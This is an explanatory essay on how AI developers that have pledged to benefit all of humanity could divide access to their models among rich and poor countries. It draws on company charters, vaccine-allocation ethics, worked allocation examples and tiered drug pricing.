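# How an AI developer that has pledged to benefit everyone should allocate access across countries

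## What the developers have promised, and what there is to share

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all say that they work for the benefit of humanity, but people do not have equal access to their models. Access means being able to use a model in practice, which depends on whether the company offers it in a country, whether people there can afford it, and whether it works in their language and on their phones and connections. Price matters most in low- and middle-income countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the World Bank's definition of these as countries with a national income per person of $14,005 or less in 2023. They range from Malawi to Brazil and hold most of the world's people. Benefit sharing means deliberate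 efforts to widen international access to the gains from AI. How much of it a developer owes depends primarily on what it promised.

### The wording of the pledges

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, has made the most detailed pledge of the three. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. The Charter's strongest sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, as a trustee must for the beneficiaries of a trust.

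Anthropic states its purpose in the certificate of incorporation it files with the state of Delaware. The programmer Willison (2026) found that in 2021 this purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the ending to the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither version mentions who should be able to use the models. The nearest thing to a pledge on access is the last of the five aims in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), "AI's benefits are shared by everyone".

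Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In 2023 the company spoke of ensuring that AI "benefits everyone", according to Dennis and colleagues. Humanity can benefit on the whole while half its countries go without, but when a developer promises to benefit "everyone" or "all of humanity", an outsider can ask who has been left out. Still, none of the three mission statements sets a price, a share or a date. A promise of benefit is also not a promise of access, since a patient can benefit from a drug that scientists found with AI without ever using a chatbot.

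### Their legal status

OpenAI's pledge has the most legal backing. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. But the board decides how to weigh these interests and what to report about them, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University.

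Two state attorneys general set conditions before they allowed OpenAI's restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries of the nonprofit are "all of humanity", and the attorney general represents them. The department also describes the mission as including the safe development "and distribution" of the technology. No other official text comes closer to making access part of the purpose. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company and the nonprofit would have the same mission, that the company would publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out that mission, and that the company would report publicly on its progress at least once a year. As of September 2026, the first report had not appeared, according to Not For Private Gain (2026),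 a group that campaigns over the restructuring.

The same agreement contains two clauses that matter for countries other than the United States. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. That rule would cover a decision to hold back a dangerous model, but directors may weigh profit in ordinary decisions, such as what to charge in Kenya. The other clause states that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California "which benefit the People of California". It does not forbid spending abroad, but the officials who supervise the promise to benefit humanity answer to California's voters.

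Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company that the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to drop an unprofitable commitment, though the arrangement doesn't oblige it to make one. Google DeepMind has no comparable structure. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that its owner, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. She also argues that all three companies settle conflicts between mission and money in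 favour of money, whatever their legal form.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, restates the mission and sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's sentence on a fiduciary duty to humanity and its promise to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. It also omits the "stop-and-assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. In place of that clause, Altman expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects.

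The new text is much more concrete about access, though, than the Charter, which dealt with benefits. Altman writes of "giving everyone access to AI" and of putting it "in the hands of as many people as possible", with key decisions made democratically and not by AI laboratories alone. OpenAI went further in June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed among the company's three main goals to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and wrote that AI should be available to everyone "to use as much as they need". Read literally, that sets no upper limit on claims to computing power.

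Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, interprets the revision as a move away from AGI and towards a wider rollout of the technology. The language has also shifted from that of a trustee to that of a supplier. A trustee has obligations to its beneficiaries even when they are expensive to meet. A supplier also wants many users, so the two would treat most of the world's middle class the same way. They would act differently towards people who cost more to serve than they will ever bring in, which includes a large share of people in poor countries. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the general point about Anthropic in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

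OpenAI has not repealed its Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. The agreements with the attorneys general name the Charter as the source of the principles that the company must use, and under the California agreement the nonprofit's directors also owe fiduciary duties to the mission and to the public beneficiaries. Yet when OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda that June, it named the five new principles as its guide, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still stands by stop-and-assist. Both statements are therefore in force, and regulators can point to the Charter while management quotes the new principles. The new principles are easier to amend. Under "adaptability", Altman reserves the right to update them, promises to be open about it, and can imagine trading some empowerment for more resilience, which would give users less latitude when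 the risks grow.

### What a developer can share

Dennis and colleagues divide what could be shared into three kinds: the resources that go into AI, access to finished models, and the money AI generates.

Resources that could be shared include computing power (compute), skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. A company or a group of states could fund a shared pool of chips, much as European countries jointly fund particle physics at CERN, or pay for cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Sharing resources suits governments that want to build their own systems and depend less on foreign ones, but it is the hardest kind of sharing to do well. Chips are of little use without engineers, engineers tend to leave for richer countries, and the United States restricts the export of the best chips for strategic reasons.

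Financial proceeds are the most flexible gift, because the recipient can spend them on something other than AI. The sums could be large. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit, ABC News reported, and its founders say they will give away 80% of what they own. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, mentions other designs, such as a promise to give away profits above a threshold, or a global fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends internationally. However, money gives a country no say in how the technology develops, and neither company's equity pledge reserves a portion for poor countries.

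A developer controls access to its models more directly than anything else it could share. Access comes in several forms, which differ in what the user can do and how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What the user pays | Developer's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier | Chat with a model, usually a weaker one or with a cap on use | Nothing beyond a device and a connection | Full: it sets the model, the cap and the list of countries |
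| Subscription | Use stronger models with higher limits | A flat monthly fee | Full |
| API (application programming interface) | Build the model into one's own software | A fee for each token, a fragment of a word, that goes in or out | Full, through the contract and the account |
| Another firm's application | Use a finished tool, for instance for clinics or schools | Whatever that firm charges, including part of the API fee | Indirect, through the firm's API account |
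| Open weights | Download the trained model, run it and alter it | No fee, but the cost of the hardware | Almost none |

In January 2025 Google offered free use of its Gemini 1.5 Pro API, limited to 50 requests a day, which is enough to try an idea but far too few to run a hospital service. A free tier in the chat application helps individuals, while a cheap API helps the local firms and ministries that could serve millions of others. In one of Anthropic's own examples, a team with the International Rescue Committee in Burkina Faso used the company's model, Claude, to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and probably few of those patients had a Claude account.

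Some of this sharing happens without any pledge. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries in early 2025, and competition was quickly lowering the price per token. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy first among the objections to benefit sharing, since the market may spread the benefits anyway. This objection is strong for a free chatbot in a large middle-income country, where a company already wants users, but much weaker for a small, poor country whose language is unprofitable to serve. A developer also doesn't fulfill its pledge by counting ordinary commercial growth as charity.

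### Why medicines are the closest precedent

Drug companies have faced this problem for decades, and the economics are similar. Most of the cost of a new drug comes before the first sale, and making one more dose often costs little. Suppose a pill costs $1 to make and sells for $50. A patient who can pay only $5 goes without, although selling to that patient at $5 would earn the company $4, as long as richer customers kept paying $50. The people who need the drug most are often the least able to pay, and because patents keep rival sellers out, one firm decides whether to charge them less.

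Each of these elements has a counterpart in AI. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that for Gemini Ultra cost $191 million, and both models are now old. Once a company has trained a model, it can serve another user for a small fraction of that cost. Few companies sell frontier models, and as of January 2025 they were mainly in the United States and China. The $20 monthly fee for ChatGPT Plus came to at least a fifth of average income in the low-income countries. Global health also offers a working example of international subsidy in Gavi, the alliance through which donors help poorer countries buy vaccines.

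The comparison weakens in four places.

One difference between AI and drugs is marginal cost, which for AI is low but never negligible. Every query uses scarce chips, and models tend to give better answers when they spend more compute. When chips are short, serving a query from Lagos means not serving one from London, so its true cost is whatever the London customer would have paid. AI developers face such shortages routinely, whereas drug makers face them mainly in emergencies, such as the first year of a pandemic vaccine. AI developers also have less profit to give away than the big drug companies. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the filing that Lévesque cites. A company can also lower the quality of an AI service without anyone noticing, by serving a smaller model or giving it less time to work,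 whereas vaccine doses are standardized.

AI models also go out of date faster than vaccines. A good vaccine that arrives ten years late still protects a child. In January 2025 users needed a $20 subscription for o1, OpenAI's advanced reasoning model; by August 2026 OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.6 on its home page and offering a version of it, Luna, to free users. The harm from a one-year delay depends on the use. Someone who wants a prescription explained loses little by using last year's model, but a software firm may lose a contract to foreign rivals.

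The risk of misuse gives AI developers a reason to refuse access that drug companies seldom have. When cheap HIV pills leak from a poor country to a rich one, the manufacturer loses revenue, but a highly capable model that reaches someone who misuses it may harm third parties. Altman himself raises the possibility of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. Misuse is also a convenient reason for developers to give, because outsiders cannot easily tell a real security limit from a commercial one.

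Finally, a developer can switch off a service remotely, closing an account or cutting off a whole country overnight. Dennis and colleagues count the ability to adjust or withdraw cloud access as one advantage for the giver, but warn that powerful states could use it to put pressure on recipients. A health ministry that builds its triage line on a foreign API therefore takes a risk that it does not take with a warehouse of medicine. Open weights are the exception, because the developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. This makes them the most dependable form of access, but also the hardest to reconcile with worries about misuse.

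### The decisions, in order

To keep its pledge, a developer first needs an allocation rule, a stated principle for dividing a limited supply, such as equal shares per person or priority to the greatest need. Its choice of rule depends on why it thinks it owes anything to people far away. Next it must decide whether to charge less in poorer countries, which drug makers call tiered pricing. People below a certain income can't afford even the marginal cost, so the company also has to decide what to give away, to whom and for how long. It may find that others can supply a country better than it can, under a licence or with open weights. If chips run short in the meantime, it must ration access, and it will do so more fairly if it has chosen the method beforehand. Security concerns or a government order may require it to exclude some users or whole countries, and it then has to decide how narrow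 the exclusion should be. The service also has to work in languages such as Hausa and Quechua, over weak mobile signals, and for people nobody has shown how to use it, all of which costs money. Finally, it must decide whether to put any of this in writing, in a form that outsiders can check and enforce.

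## Choosing a rule for who gets how much

Philosophers disagree about whether a developer owes anything to people who may never be profitable customers, and each answer favours a different allocation rule.

### The case that everyone has a claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to build them. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, a company to which the argument applies. Material benefits are goods or services that a person can actually use. In a village without a mobile signal, legal access to a chatbot would not count, but a clinic that uses AI to treat the villagers would, as would a share of the profits.

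The paper opens with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the patent for free. By current estimates, the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Few people would defend the Chamberlens, but it is harder to say what they owed, to whom, and why. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five reasons.

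The first possible basis for a rule is human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower idea, that people have a claim to whatever they need for a minimally decent life, such as health care and education. This includes a claim to a technology if it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet such a need. They acknowledge that AI is not yet necessary for most of these needs. States have the first duty to meet the claim, but if they fail, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which may be a company. The claim ends once people's basic needs are met, so it could justify providing a triage service in Malawi but not a coding assistant for a comfortable student in São Paulo.

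The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Under its strictest form, everyone must always bring about the best possible outcome, which many philosophers reject as too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker principle: anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it. Frontier models are expensive, so much depends on what counts as little cost. They measure the cost against the gain, which makes it look small, while other philosophers hold that the absolute size of a sacrifice matters too. Once a model is trained, only the cost of serving more people counts, so under this principle a company with idle chips must do much more than one that is turning paying customers away.

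Their third reason is the accident of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither child chose where to be born. Many people accept that this is unfair but deny that any particular company must put it right. Others ask why the remedy should be technology and not cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that access to technologies such as steam power and electricity strongly influenced which countries grew rich, and that governments are not making cash transfers on the scale required. Their argument is about what to do when governments fall short, so a developer could also satisfy it by sending money.

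The fourth reason is that AI developers depend on other people's contributions. They draw on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and an online commons of data, and they do so deliberately and for profit. Miners, teachers and taxpayers in many countries also contribute to the work today. The argument is that people who take so much from a common stock owe something to those who maintain it. It is weakest as a case for benefiting everyone, because it is hard to show that every fisher, farmer and small child has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace the contributions person by person, so the practical choice is to let everyone benefit. They add that a fully universal claim might need the further premise that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common.

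A final approach appeals to global economic justice. People cannot opt out of the world economy, and governments enforce its rules with sanctions and treaties. Some of those rules protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer countries. On this view, a system that shapes people's lives so deeply must be fair to them, and companies that profit from it share the responsibility for making it fair.

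Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think that any one of these arguments settles the matter. Some are strong but leave people out, and the ones that cover everyone depend on contested moral theories. Together, they think, the arguments create a strong presumption in favor of benefiting everyone, which other considerations could still outweigh. They allow inventors a larger return than other people and reject only a claim to exclusive benefit. They would accept markets, subsidies, openly released models or a share of the profits as the method, as long as everyone receives something significant. Their position does not tell a developer how to divide access between countries, such as whether to offer its next million accounts in Nigeria or in France.

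### Two objections

In *The Problem of Global Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005) argues that duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights are universal, but duties to limit economic inequality arise only among people who share a state, because a state forces its laws on its citizens and does so in their name. Since there is no world state, there is no worldwide duty to limit economic inequality. On this view, an American company might owe people in Malawi help in an epidemic, but it would not owe them the same subscription Americans get at a price Malawians can afford.

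Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, reply that duties beyond humanitarian aid can arise without a world state. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization already make decisions that bind people in many countries, and these can create such duties. It is doubtful that a chatbot company stands in any such relation to its users, because nobody has to sign up, and a person in Malawi who has never used the service is not subject to its rules. Nagel's view therefore most weakens the arguments from birth and from economic justice. It hardly affects the argument from human rights, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves quote Nagel in support of that argument.

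The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick raises a more radical objection in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and who will sell it only on the researcher's own terms. Nozick argues that the researcher has not wronged the sick, because they are no worse off than if the researcher had never existed. But he thinks the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because the others would have had water if nobody had claimed it.

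A frontier model resembles the drug more than the water hole, since it would not exist without its developer. One difference is that Nozick's researcher uses chemicals that are easy to obtain, whereas AI developers compete for scarce chips. That alone would probably not breach Nozick's rule, which he expects to apply only in catastrophes. He also says that inventors who reach the same result independently must be free to use it, and suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time independent discovery would have taken. That time is short in a field where several companies are working on similar models. Once it has passed, rivals would be free to compete, but the first inventor would not be obliged to serve anyone as a result.

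Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that it is hard to explain how one person's work can oblige everyone else to respect an exclusive claim, especially if many others contributed to the result. This is unlikely to settle the matter for readers who start from strong property rights. But the dispute matters less for a developer that has made a pledge. On Nozick's view, an owner may set the terms on which a product is available, and OpenAI chose to promise that its technology would benefit all of humanity. A company that has made that promise can't defend an unequal allocation by saying that it never owed anyone anything.

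### Four rules

Four rules cover most of the ways in which a developer could divide its capacity.

Under *ability to pay*, the developer serves the highest bidders until its capacity runs out. Companies do this by default, and Nozick would not object. It also raises the most money for the next model. But a high bid may reflect a high income more than a great need. A bank that pays $200 for a summary of its meetings may gain less from it than a farmer would from advice he can pay only $5 for.

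*Equal shares per person* gives each country capacity in proportion to its population. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate, and it treats everyone as having the same standing, but it doesn't account for large differences in people's needs.

Under the rule of *greatest gain first*, each unit of capacity goes where it does the most good. This rule follows most naturally from beneficence. But a developer that adopts it must estimate the gains, and people who would gain little may receive nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who holds that weaker claims "require some satisfaction" even when stronger ones exist.

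Under a *guaranteed floor*, the developer offers everyone a minimum first and sells the rest. This rule comes closest to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's conclusion that everyone is owed something and some people are owed more. Nagel could accept a floor that covered only basic needs. The level is hard to set, because a floor of three questions a day would satisfy the wording of a pledge but change very little.

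### The Fair Priority Model

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) attempted to write a detailed rule of this kind for countries in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*. They addressed it to governments, vaccine makers and COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. Many of the makers had promised "broad and equitable" distribution, and Emanuel and colleagues wanted to specify what that promise meant. Frontier AI developers are now in much the same position.

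The Fair Priority Model combines the values of benefiting people and limiting harm, giving priority to the disadvantaged, and showing equal moral concern for everyone. It mainly favors whoever would gain most, but what counts as a gain changes as the emergency eases.

In the first phase, doses go where each one would prevent the most lost years of life. Allocators calculate those years from the lowest death rates found anywhere in the world, so a death at 30 counts as a loss of nearly 60 years in both Chad and Japan. If they used national life expectancy, deaths in poor countries would count as smaller losses because people there die younger. The second phase might begin when the years of life lost to COVID-19 fall to about the level of influenza. Allocators then also consider how much a dose would reduce the poverty gap, meaning the shortfall of poor people's incomes below a poverty line,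 and how much national income it would save. In the third phase, countries with the fastest transmission come first, until every country has enough vaccine to stop the spread.

The model also limits how far a government may favour its own citizens. A government may keep doses until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. After that, it should release them if they would prevent substantial harm in countries that have not controlled the virus. AI has no equivalent threshold, because a vaccinated person needs no further doses for a while, but a software firm can always use more computing power. Rich countries' demand will therefore not reach a limit that frees capacity for others.

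One critic of the model, the bioethicist Harris (2020), objected in *Combatting Covid-19* to counting years instead of lives. Harris argued that a 70-year-old who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, just as a 17-year-old does, so a formula that ranks the younger person higher does not show equal concern for persons. Emanuel and colleagues think an early death is worse because it prevents someone from using their skills and reaching their goals. Data cannot settle this disagreement, but the choice between counting years and counting lives changes which countries come first.

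Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues (2021), in *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines*, argued that fairness is owed to people rather than countries, so nobody should have lower priority because they live where clinics and cold storage are scarce. Emanuel and colleagues had accepted that allocators may hold back doses that a country cannot administer, because those doses would be wasted, though they added that fairness might also require helping the country build the infrastructure. Both groups support that help, but they disagree about whether a country's limited capacity can justify giving it fewer doses in the meantime. An AI developer faces the same question when deciding how much access to allocate to a country where few people are online.

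Emanuel and colleagues also anticipated the objection that their model would reward governments that had handled the pandemic badly. They answered that the people at risk often had little say in their government's response, and that doctors do not refuse to treat smokers with lung cancer. They responded to the worry that countries would exaggerate their outbreaks to get more vaccine by saying that governments also need to reassure investors and travellers. This second answer would not work for AI, because a ministry loses nothing by overstating how much its schools would gain from a better model.

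The most practical objection to allocating by need was political. The World Health Organization planned to begin with equal shares by population, and its chief scientist warned that with "a very idealistic model, you may be left with nothing". Herzog, Norheim and colleagues (2021), in *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines*, pointed out that equal shares would send vaccine to places that barely needed it, such as Taiwan, with seven covid deaths, and New Zealand, with 25. They also doubted that a small guaranteed share would attract rich countries, many of which already had their own deals with manufacturers. Experts interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the guaranteed share had helped persuade a variety of countries to join, including some that paid for their own doses. Sharma, Kawa and Gomber (2022), in *WHO's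 allocation framework for COVAX*, concluded that allocation by need was better in theory, but that equal shares would probably prevent more deaths once politics was considered. A single developer has less reason to compromise this way, since dividing its capacity requires the consent of its investors but not of more than 170 governments.

### How much the choice of rule mattered

*Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* (Hogan, Winskill and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules for allocating 2 billion vaccine doses in a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. Serving rich countries first prevented 513 deaths per million people worldwide, and equal shares by population prevented 650. Equal shares prevented 1,324 when each country also vaccinated people over 65 first. A plan optimised across both countries and age groups prevented 1,672.

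Reaching the right people within each country therefore made more difference than dividing the doses fairly between countries. An equal split between countries, with sensible priorities within each, achieved about four-fifths of the best possible result.

The optimised plan also changed greatly with the researchers' goals and assumptions, and it did not always favour poor countries. High-income countries have 16% of the world's people but received 33% of the doses, mainly because their populations are older. When the researchers counted years of life instead of deaths, low-income countries' share rose from 6% to 26%, at the expense of upper-middle-income countries. When they assumed stricter limits on social contact, high-income countries' share fell to 14%.

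A developer knows much less about the gains from AI than epidemiologists knew about deaths from COVID-19, and it has no common unit for comparing a correct diagnosis with a better essay. Basing the whole allocation on estimates of those gains would be unwise. A simple split between countries, combined with a serious effort to steer each country's share towards clinics, schools and other valuable uses, may come close to the best result with much less risk.

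### An example with three countries

Suppose a developer can serve 90 million users. Country A is rich and has 50 million people, 95% of whom can get online. Country B is middle-income and has 150 million people, 60% of whom can get online. Country C is poor and has 100 million people, 25% of whom can get online. Everyone who can get online wants the service, and people in richer countries always outbid people in poorer ones. Each user gains 1 unit of benefit in A, 2 in B and 3 in C, because people in poorer countries have fewer alternatives, such as a doctor nearby. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

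| Rule | Users in A (millions) | Users in B (millions) | Users in C (millions) | Total gain (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | 47.5 | 42.5 | 0 | 132.5 |
| Equal shares per person | 15 | 45 | 25, of 30 offered | 180 |
| Greatest gain first | 0 | 65 | 25 | 205 |
| Floor of 10% of each population, rest sold | 47.5 | 32.5 | 10 | 142.5 |

Allocating by ability to pay produces the smallest total, because A's users come first although they gain the least. Allocating by greatest gain produces the largest total but leaves 50 million people in A with nothing. A developer that did this could hardly claim to benefit everyone, and it would also lose its best customers.

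Under equal shares, a developer may offer a country more places than its people can use. C is entitled to 30 million places, but only 25 million of its people can get online, so 5 million places go unused. Giving them to B would raise the total from 180 to 190. A developer that reported only the places it had offered would overstate C's share by a fifth. None of the rules reaches the 75 million people in C who are offline, unless a clinic or a school uses the service on their behalf.

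The value of getting more people online also depends on the rule. Suppose another 10 million people in C gain a connection. Under equal shares, C would fill its 5 million empty places and the total would rise by 15 units. Under greatest gain, 10 million places would move from B to C, adding 10 units. Under ability to pay, nothing would change, because C's new users would still be outbid. A government therefore has good reason to ask which rule the developer uses before paying for mobile masts.

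The greatest-gain rule is sensitive to errors in the estimates, as it was in the vaccine model. If users in C gained 1.5 units each instead of 3, perhaps because the model worked badly in their language, B would move ahead of C. B has exactly 90 million people online, so it would take every place and C's allocation would fall from 25 million to zero. In practice, the developer would make these estimates. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that the idea of "sharing" may mirror dependency, and note that poorer countries value control over AI as well as access to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the right to a say in how a technology is governed from the right to benefit from it. A developer that uses estimates of gain should at least publish them and let the countries concerned dispute them.

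A less obvious problem with the floor is that the places it gives the poor country, C, all come from the middle country, B. The floor guarantees 5 million places to A, 15 million to B and 10 million to C, and leaves 60 million for sale. Buyers in A take 42.5 million of these, so all of A's online population is still served, and B gets the remaining 17.5 million. Compared with allocation by ability to pay, C gains 10 million users, B loses 10 million, and A loses none.

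Raising the floor does not solve this at first, because A keeps all its users and B alone gives up places until the floor passes 17% of each population. If the developer instead took C's 10 million places from A, A would have 37.5 million users, B 42.5 million and C 10 million, and the total gain would rise from 142.5 to 152.5. But sales to A earn the most, so a developer that guarantees a floor without stating who will give up capacity for it is likely to take the places from countries like B.

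## Setting different prices in different countries

In practice a developer allocates most access through its prices, and a single worldwide price would defeat any rule meant to reach poor countries. The usual remedy is tiered pricing, which means charging less in poorer countries. Moon, Jambert and colleagues (2011), in *A win-win solution?*, distinguish tiered pricing, which depends on whether the seller can charge less abroad and still make a fair profit, from equity pricing, which depends on whether the buyer can afford the product. A company can therefore have tiered prices that few poor people can afford. A company that has made no pledge to benefit everyone may also adopt tiered pricing, because it usually raises profits.

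### Why two prices earn more than one

Suppose a company sells in two countries and nobody can carry the product from one to the other. In each country it chooses a price, p, and each sale costs it c, the marginal cost. If it raises the price by 1%, it earns 1% more from every customer who stays, but it loses the whole margin, p − c, on every customer who leaves. The percentage of customers who leave is the elasticity of demand. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so 1% of p must equal the elasticity times 1% of p − c. Rearranged, that gives the standard rule:

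(p − c)/p = 1/elasticity

The company should set lower profit margins in countries where customers are more sensitive to price. People on low incomes tend to be more sensitive, so this rule usually produces lower prices in poorer countries.

In an invented example, serving a user costs $1 a month. In the rich country, 100 − 5p million people subscribe at a monthly price of p dollars, so each extra dollar drives away 5 million and nobody pays $20. In the poor country, 200 − 40p million people subscribe, and nobody pays $5. Monthly profit in the rich country is (p − 1)(100 − 5p) million dollars, which is highest at $10.50, where elasticity is about 1.1 and the margin is about 90% of the price. In the poor country, profit is highest at $3, where elasticity is 1.5 and the margin is two-thirds of the price.

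| Policy | Price, rich country | Price, poor country | Users, rich (millions) | Users, poor (millions) | Monthly profit before training costs ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10.50 | $3 | 47.5 | 80 | 611 |
| Best single price | $10.50 | $10.50 | 47.5 | 0 | 451 |
| Best single price that both countries will pay | $3.83 | $3.83 | 80.8 | 46.7 | 361 |
| Poor country pays marginal cost | $10.50 | $1 | 47.5 | 160 | 451 |
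| Separate prices, room for 100 million users | $11.11 | $3.61 | 44.4 | 55.6 | 594 |

A company that charges a single price earns the most by ignoring the poor country. A uniform price does have advantages, and *Factors influencing global antiretroviral procurement prices* lists two of them. Nobody can buy in a low-price country and resell in a high-price one, and no government can complain that it pays more than its neighbours. Pfizer launched its HIV drug maraviroc at one global price. Poorer countries are less able to pay such a price, so charging every country the same is less fair than it sounds.

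Charging a different price in each country gives access to 80 million people whom the single price excludes, and it raises profit by $160 million. But 160 million people in the poor country would pay at least what it costs to serve them, and the profit-maximising price reaches only half of them. A developer that has pledged to benefit everyone has to decide whether to serve the other 80 million.

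A company can charge somewhat less than the price that maximizes its profit and lose little. If it lowers the poor country's price from $3 to $2.50, it gains 20 million users and gives up $10 million a month, or 50 cents for each new user. A cut to $2 adds 40 million users for $40 million, about 6.5% of total profit. Pricing at cost adds 80 million users and gives up the full $160 million profit from that country. If anyone who can do great good at little cost should do it, the company would find it hard to justify refusing the first dollar of reduction.

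If a chip shortage limits the company to 100 million users, the cost of serving each one, including the opportunity cost of turning another customer away, rises from $1 to $2.22. The company raises both prices, and the rich country loses 3.1 million users, about 6%, while the poor country loses 24.4 million, about 31%. If capacity fell to 37.5 million, the poor country would get no access. Tiered pricing therefore protects users in poor countries least when supply is short, unless the developer has reserved places for them.

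According to ISPOR's *International Reference Pricing Comes to America*, the Trump administration argues that drug makers give foreign buyers deep discounts and recover the money from Americans. In the example, the same complaint about the AI company would be false when capacity is ample, because the rich country pays $10.50 whether or not the company sells abroad. It becomes partly true when there is room for only 100 million users, because the rich country then pays $11.11 instead of the $10.50 it would pay as the only customer. AI developers run short of capacity more often than drug companies do, so they are more exposed to the complaint.

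The other threat is leakage, in which buyers in the high-price country get the product at the low price. Each rich subscriber who pays $3 instead costs the company $7.50. The poor country brings in $160 million, so selling there stops being worthwhile once about 21 million of the 47.5 million rich subscribers, or 45%, have switched. Smaller amounts of leakage still hurt poor customers, because they give the company a reason to raise the low price. If 10 million rich subscribers switched, the company's best price in the poor country would be about $3.13, and 5 million poor users would drop out.

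The argument holds only if demand in poor countries is sensitive to price, and in very unequal countries it may not be. Suppose 10 million people in a country would pay up to $10 and another 90 million would pay up to $1.50, again with a marginal cost of $1. The company earns $90 million if it charges $10 and sells only to the richer group, but $50 million if it charges $1.50 and serves everybody. It will choose $10, although the average person there is poor. Moon and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison of 13 countries in which medicine prices rose with inequality, while average income made no significant difference.

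### The record in medicines

Drug companies have used tiered pricing since about 2000, when several began offering HIV drugs to poor countries at reduced prices. Moon and three colleagues reviewed the results for five groups of products and concluded that competition lowers prices further than tiered pricing does. Three of the four worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that campaigns for cheap generic drugs, but independent evidence on HIV drugs supports their conclusion.

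In *Global strategies to reduce the price of antiretroviral medicines* (2009), Waning, Kaplan and colleagues analysed 7,253 purchases of 24 HIV products, worth $519 million, made between July 2002 and October 2007. They adjusted for the buyer's income group, order size, year and the drug's quality approval. For 18 products, they could compare the brand's tiered price with the price of a generic, a copy made by another firm. The brand cost 23% to 498% more for 15 of these. The gap was widest for nevirapine, with a median price of $438 a year for the brand and $66 for the generic. The researchers found no link between order size and price for 19 of the 24 products.

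Two brand-name drugs were cheaper than their generics, by 63% and 73%. One was lopinavir/ritonavir, a drug for patients whose first treatment has failed. It had little generic competition, and Waning and colleagues found that brands with tiered prices were cheaper than generics only in such cases. The drug's price history is the best documented example of how a single seller sets tiered prices.

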